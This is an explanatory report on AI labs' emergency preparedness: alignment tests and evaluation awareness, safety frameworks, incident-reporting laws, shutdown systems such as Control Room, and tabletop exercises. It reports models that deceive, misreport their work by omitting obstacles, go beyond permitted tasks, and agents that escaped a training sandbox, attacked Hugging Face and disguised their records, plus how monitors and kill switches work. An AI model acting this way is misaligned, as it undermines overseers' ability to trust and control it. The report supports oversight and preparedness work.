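Realistic retesting is the hardest step. One approach is to build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging evidence about real use, not just test performance, though it comes from the company that built the model.

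A model can recognise a test even when the test uses real material. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes simulations of real use alongside fixed tests and audits. Infobae reports the company's warning that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated responses of its tools, even when the conversation is real. Newer models may also recognise a scenario that fooled earlier ones, so a lab should measure how recognisable each test is every time it uses the test on a new model.

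Outsiders could help judge whether the new tests are better. In November 2026 the non-profit Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI studying how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises insights for both the public and the company.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests can stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said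 it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

Although the model was worse in some ways, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

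OpenAI acted because the model failed its tests, and it did not list evaluation awareness among its reasons. But the danger with evaluation awareness is that an unsafe model passes. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch over bad results, but it provides no evidence about what the company would do if it had reason to distrust passing results.

GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to that case. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI still released it, with what the company calls its strongest safeguards yet. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a milder version of one complaint about GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the remaining risk acceptable. But if an unsafe model would often recognise these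 tests and behave well, similar scores are weaker evidence of safety for GPT-6.2 than they were for the less aware GPT-6.

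## What labs have published and what the law requires

Outsiders can judge a decision like the release of GPT-6.2 Astra only against what the lab had said it would do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. The frameworks typically set a threshold for each ability, then describe how the company will protect its models' weights, what safeguards a released model will have and when the company would hold a model back.

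This structure works for dangers that build up over weeks, such as a model in training that keeps getting better at designing pathogens. The frameworks give much less guidance to an engineer who sees somebody copying the weights at two in the morning.

### Triggers and the authority to stop a model

Frameworks usually require action when a model gains a certain ability. OpenAI, for example, adds safeguards when it rates a model "High" or "Critical" in areas such as hacking. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold", and committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council would then review and approve the plan. Approving a plan after the alert is reasonable if the alert is a test result, but it would be far too slow during a theft.

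This kind of trigger also depends on the lab estimating the model's abilities correctly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs, so labs have a reason to use it only on models they already consider dangerous. A more cautious lab would monitor every agent that can run code, however capable it thinks the model is.

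The frameworks are vaguer about who has the authority to stop a model. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assessed models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. These arrangements are for decisions that can wait for a meeting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

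OpenAI has since built something much closer to an emergency control. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system that gives every research task its own identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. If somebody has stopped the task, Control Room denies the request and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores permissions. A second model that monitors training runs can also trigger a stop.

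If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request stops until it is working again. OpenAI first applied this rule to research on its most advanced models. The rule prevents an agent from keeping itself running by attacking Control Room, but an ordinary fault could halt all of the company's research.

A fast off switch helps only after somebody decides to use it. When an agent reached the internet during training on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If California is right that the run continued for about two more hours, nearly all the delay came after the review began, and a faster switch would have made little difference.

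OpenAI has written more about restarting training than its competitors have. It now requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it. Three days after publication, it resumed training its most capable models, ending an 11-day pause.

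The 2025 frameworks again tied notification mainly to models' abilities. Anthropic said it would tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. Neither policy would have led a lab to tell Hugging Face that someone else's agents were on its servers.

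### The lost drills and the weakened pledge

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to let staff practise their default responses to fast-moving emergencies and build "muscle memory", and to test whether the company would resist commercial pressure. OpenAI left the drills out of the revised framework it published in April 2025.

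OpenAI may still hold drills privately, but it dropped its public promise to hold one every year. That promise was one of the few commitments that dealt directly with emergencies, and it was easy to check because anyone could ask when the last drill took place. Anthropic similarly promised in its 2024 policy to run exercises for incidents such as a theft of model weights, but didn't say how often. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework again, and it could use the rewrite to restore the promise.

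Anthropic drew more attention when it removed its 2023 pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

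A reasonable argument for this is that if the most careful lab stops and the others carry on, the next dangerous model will come from a less careful lab. But labs are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead. The study of frameworks warns that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry.

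The labs' actions since then are more encouraging than what they have written. OpenAI describes its own pause as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. So a lab that has made no firm pledge may still pause, but it can also decline to without breaking its word.

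### Independent reviews of the plans

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, came closest to reviewing emergency plans. In August 2026 it scored the five labs on six practices from its own standard, using only public material. The practices included logging and monitoring, halting systems after a rise in flagged behaviour, and using independent auditors. It also looked for a containment plan, which it expected to cover what access the lab would cut, who could keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when the lab would shut the model down.

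OpenAI did best, with 3 out of 5. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), this was because it had repeatedly stopped work after incidents and described what had to happen before the work resumed. It had no formal public plan for the next incident. Part of its score therefore depended on having had incidents, because a lab that had never lost control of an agent would have had no such pauses to cite.

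In a review of AI labs, Meta and Anthropic scored lowest on publishing a containment plan, Inc. Russia reports. Google said the review did not reflect all its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta also wouldn't say whether it had one, and pointed to its existing risk framework. OpenAI said it has used its process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline.

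*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

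The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance, which is a serious weakness in a plan for emergencies. For loss of control, the companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

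The researchers acknowledge that these scores depend partly on their own judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy, so Anthropic ranked first for its earlier policy, which included the pause pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on a range of safety practices, not just their frameworks. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and has outside reviewers assign the grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the top grades as a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that the reviewers said these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

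For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) had already found no public plan from either OpenAI or Anthropic for controlling models used inside the company. Anthropic had promised to explain how it was managing the risk of misaligned models, but only once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers.

Anthropic came first in two of these reviews and near the bottom for containment plans in the third. These results are compatible because a company can publish good general policies and still not say who would switch off a model. Before using a single ranking to choose between labs, it helps to check what it measured.

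All three reviews depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Guidelight did not claim that a lab without a public plan has no plan. An excellent plan would score badly if the lab kept it secret, while a polished public document would earn a good score even if the night-shift staff had never read it. The scores show how little an outsider can verify, so a low score is a good reason to ask a lab for more evidence, but weak evidence that it would respond badly in an emergency.

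### Should labs publish their plans?

Labs have some good reasons to keep their emergency plans secret. A thief who knew that an alarm goes off at 50 gigabytes an hour would copy 40 an hour. An insider who knew which two people could disconnect the storage might wait until both were on a plane. Published plans may also end up in future models' training data, so an AI agent could know in advance how people will try to stop it.

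Companies also have a legal reason to keep their public promises vague. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told reporters that a company could face claims of deceptive advertising if it makes very specific public promises and then breaks them. Vague promises are legally safer, but they are of little use to people who depend on the company.

Those who want outside checks reply that companies have a strong interest in overrating themselves. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarizes his view that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning have a more specific complaint, about a problem customers would never notice. They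 say labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an auditor can read a plan that the public can't. A lab could publish who may stop a model, how long that person has to decide, when staff last practised and what must be true before a restart, since none of this would help a thief much. It could keep the alarm settings, names and telephone numbers private and let an independent auditor check them.

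OpenAI's pilot programme for four outside groups is a partial step in this direction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups may even see source code, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is far better access than Guidelight had. But the assignments concern model behaviour and whether monitoring works, and an outsider would also need to check whether someone with authority answers the phone at night.

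David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the culture of the companies, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, which supports his view. A plan would have helped only if they had felt able to stop an important test over something that looked harmless. Still, an auditor can inspect a document more easily than a culture, and a nervous junior engineer can cite a written rule.

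### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

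The law doesn't specify what a good response would be. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of a company's own framework, though the SaferAI researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives labs a reason to keep their commitments vague. A lab that promises to stop a rogue agent within 30 minutes could be fined for taking 40, but would face little risk if it had promised only "appropriate action". The law handles secrecy better. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

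Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
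- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

Under the first item, if a foreign state stole the most dangerous model in the world, this law wouldn't require the lab to report it until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might apply, but stealing model weights alone may not count as such a breach.

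The attack on Hugging Face would also have been a borderline case. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Some agents did disguise their records, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers and California's could easily disagree about whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Amendments have brought much of the act's wording close to California's, so the main practical difference is the reporting deadline. Other states are moving toward similar laws, including Illinois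 with SB 315. A lab that operates nationally should plan for the shortest deadline.

### The European code

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

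That chapter sets the most useful deadlines for weight leaks. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office, and the code explicitly includes the theft of weights and a model copying out its own weights. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both deadlines apply even if nobody is injured. Zhang and colleagues point out that under the code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which makes early reporting easier to approve.

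If a lab that has signed the code discovers at 2 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that somebody has stolen the weights of a model it sells in Europe, it has until Saturday to tell the AI Office. It doesn't have to file an incident report with California unless somebody has been hurt, and New York's law won't be in force yet. The European deadline is counted from when the lab becomes aware of the incident, so the engineer on duty should write down the time.

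| Law or code | Weight leak | Evaluation finding that harms nobody | Unauthorised deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Plan required; report only after injury or catastrophic harm | No incident report | Report after injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model's deception shows a much higher risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, within 72 hours | No incident report | Much as in California, within 72 hours |
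| EU Code of Practice | Report within 5 days | No incident report, but the lab may have to revise its risk report | Report if it causes serious harm or a serious security breach |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Can't stop stolen copies | Not covered | Requires a way to shut the model down |

### When nobody has been harmed

Most of these rules don't cover evaluation findings. Suppose a lab discovers that a model it has already released behaves much better when it recognises a safety test, but nobody has been hurt and nothing has been stolen. California's rule on deceptive models wouldn't normally apply, since the evidence comes from tests. The lab might eventually mention the problem in the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state, usually every three months.

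The European code comes closer to requiring disclosure. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have good reason to believe the explanation no longer holds, for example because something has undermined the validity of their tests. A lab that had relied on a test its model recognised would arguably have to update its report. The update is less urgent than an incident report, but the regulator would at least learn of the finding.

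Legislators could reasonably object to going further, because most leading models recognise some tests, and an agency that was told each time would soon stop reading the reports. A narrower duty would avoid this by requiring a lab to tell the regulator, within perhaps two weeks, when it stopped trusting a test it had used to justify a release. The agency should then receive few enough reports to read them, and they should concern serious problems.

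Rules that take effect only when a model is publicly released also miss risks from internal use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models too. The incidents of 2026 strongly support this argument, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. California's law requires a plan for internal use, which is one of its better features.

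### Proposals in Congress and in China

Members of both US parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require large developers to build and maintain the technical means to shut down their models in an emergency. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's Control Room suggests that large labs could comply, at least on their own machines. The bill would do nothing about stolen copies running on a thief's machines, and a legal duty to have a switch is much weaker than a duty to test it and name the people who may use it.

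Anthropic has proposed a safety bill that applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. That threshold resembles California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It makes sense for deciding which dangers need a plan, but if labs had to report only incidents that met it, every known incident so far would be excluded. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to enact safety and security requirements. Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders also proposed that labs should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. They left open how anyone would enforce this.

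China already has a national system for emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 the government added AI security to the national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which is more than any US agency has done. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

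Zhang and colleagues consider this a good foundation, but point out that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers adopt frameworks like the Western ones, which set safety measures in advance for each level of ability. They compare these frameworks to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and place them in the prevention and monitoring phases. China would then have the same gap as the West, with more detail on when a model becomes dangerous than on what people should do after it escapes. But a Chinese lab in trouble could also call officials whose regular job is to manage emergencies.

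## Tabletop exercises and war games

Hardly anyone has managed an AI emergency, but people can practise on fictional ones. A war game is a tabletop exercise with opponents, so some players might act for a rival government or an AI system and respond to the other players' moves. Organisers have run many such exercises on AI, but in most of the published ones the players act as a government rather than a lab.

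### CISA's exercises and playbook

On 13 June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to CISA. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, mainly to establish how companies and agencies would share information and work together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is standard practice. Outsiders therefore can't judge how difficult the exercise was.

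Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco for more than 90 experts, some of them from the financial sector. This time the players tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to what companies should tell the agency about an incident and what the agency will do with the information.

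Testing a draft is a good use of an exercise, because the writers can still fix what confuses people. But the playbook is mainly about attacks on AI systems, so it would help a lab more with a theft of model weights than with an agent that leaves its sandbox.

### Games for governments

RAND runs a much longer series called "Day After", in which players advise a government during an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the series, writes that the researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 players in each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

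The scenario closest to a lab's worst case is about AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it. The players act as the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

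The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a further move against Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because the United States could hardly do both at once, players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

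Players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, and many noted that the people who could do this mostly work for AI companies. They wanted a ready-made plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and they thought the United States didn't have one.

These findings deserve some caution. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs, and only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials. The organisers also withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so it is unsurprising that players wanted to know who it was. But identifying an attacker is a real problem, since Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it announced the July 2026 break-in.

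The same caution applies to three exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

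The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against that developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They found it more useful to give specific advice to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad public warning or stay silent. A lab could draft such advice in advance.

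RAND has also published results from a biological scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) suggests better monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, earlier warning of outbreaks, and stronger intelligence work.

### Longer games and shorter ones

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts about advanced AI, runs games that cover months or years of fictional events. Players represent governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. One player's notes, *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, describe an earlier game in which an unusually capable US administration led an international agreement to pause. A player commented on another game that the Chinese side could have acted more boldly, perhaps by seeking a deal early on.

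War games are limited as forecasts because the outcome can depend on who is playing. If the person playing China is cautious, for example, the game may end peacefully for that reason alone. A lab can still learn from such a game how its decisions might look to a rival, but it will learn less about how its own staff would handle the first few hours of an emergency.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a much shorter exercise. In its fictional scenario, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting deepfakes (fake videos made with AI) is biased while people are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Players have 60 minutes to respond. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents the exercise as a way to prepare for AI failures that involve no attacker. An analysis of 169 incidents reported in the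 media between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% were unintentional. Those incidents predate today's agents, but they are a good reason not to make every exercise about hackers.

Of the published exercises, this one also has the scenario most like an evaluation finding. A lab could easily adapt it by replacing the biased tool with a safety test that a model recognised as a test.

Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. She therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during those weeks. An exercise is an easy way to check whether such a plan exists and whether anyone can follow it.

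### What the labs are rehearsing

Labs disclose little about their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They also assumed that Democrats who won in the November midterm elections would move quickly to shut down AI.

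According to Curi, the planning includes working through worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and they wanted to shape the policies that leaders would turn to after a disaster.

Curi names no source for the planning itself and describes no exercise, so it is unclear whether anyone played through a scenario. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed only that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it did not treat them as inevitable. This suggests OpenAI still practises in some form after dropping its public promise of yearly drills, but the company did not say how often it practises, who takes part, or whether any scenario involves stolen model weights or a political revolt.

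Retellings soon overstated Curi's report. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* said that labs were running scenarios of a runaway AI wreaking havoc. Curi had reported that they were planning for the political aftermath of a disaster, which could equally be caused by a criminal misusing an ordinary model. The retelling also described the companies educating Congress after an incident, whereas Curi reported that they were hurrying to do so beforehand. Labs may well rehearse how to stop a runaway model, but Curi's report is not evidence that they do.

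Curi also reports that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. They work closest to the technology, but their forecast is hard to evaluate because they are unnamed. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes a sceptic, Greg Notch of the security company Expel. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, which Notch called "far-fetched". Notch was disputing that scenario, so his comment doesn't rule out a smaller disaster.

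A company can rehearse the politics of an emergency thoroughly and still be unable to stop one. In a technical rehearsal, engineers and managers practise finding the model, cutting its access, keeping the logs and warning victims, and they can measure how many minutes this takes. In a political rehearsal, executives, lawyers and lobbyists practise explaining the event and influencing the government's response. Success is much harder to define here, and a company might think it has succeeded if it avoids a law that the public needs.

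Political exercises still have some value. Frightened legislators who don't understand AI could pass a bad law within days, and RAND's players wanted more help from people who do understand it. But the companies that teach legislators about AI have a stake in what those legislators conclude. The European officials had the same problem when they had to rely on a developer's account of its own model.

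The two kinds of response can also conflict. A security team may want to warn ten other companies tonight, while a communications team wants to wait until it has agreed on a statement. If the teams rehearse separately, they will not discover this conflict. A lab should practise both responses in one exercise and let the warning go out before the statement.

### Do exercises help?

The best evidence on such exercises comes from health care, where hospitals and public health agencies have rehearsed emergencies for decades. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the published studies. Participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, and exercises often exposed gaps in plans. Few studies checked whether the organisation then closed those gaps or coped better with a real emergency.

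Greater confidence alone is a doubtful benefit. An exercise that leaves people more confident in a bad plan could do harm by making them slower to abandon it.

A later study by Skryabina and colleagues (2020) looked at hospital staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared. This comes closer to measuring real performance than a questionnaire handed out after a drill, but the staff were still judging themselves. People who volunteer for exercises may also be more conscientious than their colleagues.

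There are also individual successes, such as the drill that preceded the 1989 airliner crash at Sioux City, and regulators make nuclear plants hold regular exercises. But no one can run a randomised trial of how organisations with and without rehearsal respond to real disasters. So there is good evidence that exercises find faults in plans, but much weaker evidence that they improve the eventual response. Since an exercise takes only a few hours and a response plan may have obvious faults, the evidence is enough to justify holding one.

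A lab can collect better evidence on small parts of its response. For example, it could telephone the executive on duty once a month, at an unannounced hour, and record whether they answer within ten minutes. One missed call at 3 a.m. is enough to show that the plan needs a deputy. But a year of answered calls doesn't prove that the person is reliable, because someone who misses 22% of such calls still has about a 5% chance of answering 12 in a row.

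### A three-hour exercise for a lab

In this invented exercise, a partner company that plans deliveries for pharmacies had permission to test a lab's unreleased model on the company's own servers. Somebody then finds the model running there without approval. The organiser spends ten minutes explaining the rules, gives the players a new message every 25 minutes, and leaves 45 minutes at the end for discussion.

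| Exercise time | Time in the story | Message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Friday, 10:40 p.m. | A night engineer at the partner writes to the lab's public address for reporting problems. Two servers are running the lab's model at full load, and nobody on shift knows why. | Is this an emergency, and who is in charge? |
| 0:35 | 11:20 p.m. | The partner's permission ended three weeks ago. The run began six days ago, using the account of an engineer who has left the partner. | Stop the run now, or watch it to learn who started it? |
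| 1:00 | Midnight | The model is planning real deliveries for 40 pharmacies. The partner's manager wants a written order before stopping it, and asks who will pay. | Who can give that order, and how will the pharmacies manage? |
| 1:25 | 12:40 a.m. | One server has sent 100 gigabytes to an unknown address and is still sending at 1 gigabit per second. | Cut the connection, and treat this as a weight leak? |
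| 1:50 | Saturday, 7 a.m. | A reporter has a screenshot of the run and asks if the lab has lost control of its model. The partner wants to restart at 9. | Whom does the lab tell first, what does it say publicly, and what must be true before a restart? |

Each player should have the role they would have in a real emergency. The lab needs its on-call engineer, the security lead, a researcher who knows the model, a lawyer, the head of communications and whoever manages the contract with the partner. It also needs the executive who can order a shutdown and their deputy. Someone from a real partner should play the partner's manager, because lab staff will tend to imagine a partner that does what the lab asks.

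After the second message, the organiser sends the executive out of the room for 50 minutes, supposedly on a flight. The deputy then has to handle the dispute over the written order and the decision to cut the connection. If the deputy says, "I would have to check with the chief executive", the organiser has already identified a problem worth fixing.

The fourth message has a hidden deadline. Suppose the smallest useful copy of the model is 250 gigabytes, and 100 gigabytes have already been sent. At 1 gigabit per second, a server sends 7.5 gigabytes a minute, so the remaining 150 gigabytes will take 20 minutes. If the players cut the connection before then, the organiser tells them at 7 a.m. that the copy is incomplete; otherwise, somebody has the model. If the players stopped the original run earlier in the exercise, the organiser can say that the data is coming from a third server that nobody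 had checked.

The players never learn who started the run. It could have been a former employee, an outsider with an old password or the model itself. They have to act without knowing the cause, as the players in RAND's game did.

Two observers watch without helping. For each message, they record when the players received it, when somebody made a decision, who made it, and whether the plan gave that person the authority. They also note any information that players asked for and couldn't get. When a player proposes to call someone, the organiser asks them to dial the number and tell whoever answers that this is an exercise. The observers record every wrong number and every call that goes to voicemail.

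Suppose the players take 12 minutes to agree that the connection must be cut, then 14 more to work out who can tell the partner to do it. The copy finishes six minutes before they act. The lab needs a clause in the partner's contract that lets the on-call engineer order a disconnection, and a phone number for the partner that somebody answers at night. The lab can see from the observers' record that these would have been easier fixes than faster technical analysis.

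### How exercises go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to choose a scenario that the team will pass. The person who wrote the response plan often writes the exercise too, and picks an emergency that the plan covers. Everyone follows the steps, the exercise ends early, and the board receives a favorable report. Ideally, someone outside the response team would write the scenario, perhaps using the most uncomfortable answers from a premortem. At least one message sent during the exercise should concern something the plan doesn't mention. If a team passes three exercises in a row without difficulty, the next one should be harder.

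Senior executives often send a substitute or leave after the opening remarks. The remaining players then have to guess what the chief executive would decide, and they usually assume a quick yes. In a real emergency, the chief executive might spend an hour asking whether a shutdown is necessary. A lab that can't get its executives to attend for three hours should at least hold a 30-minute session with them to rehearse the decisions its plan reserves for them.

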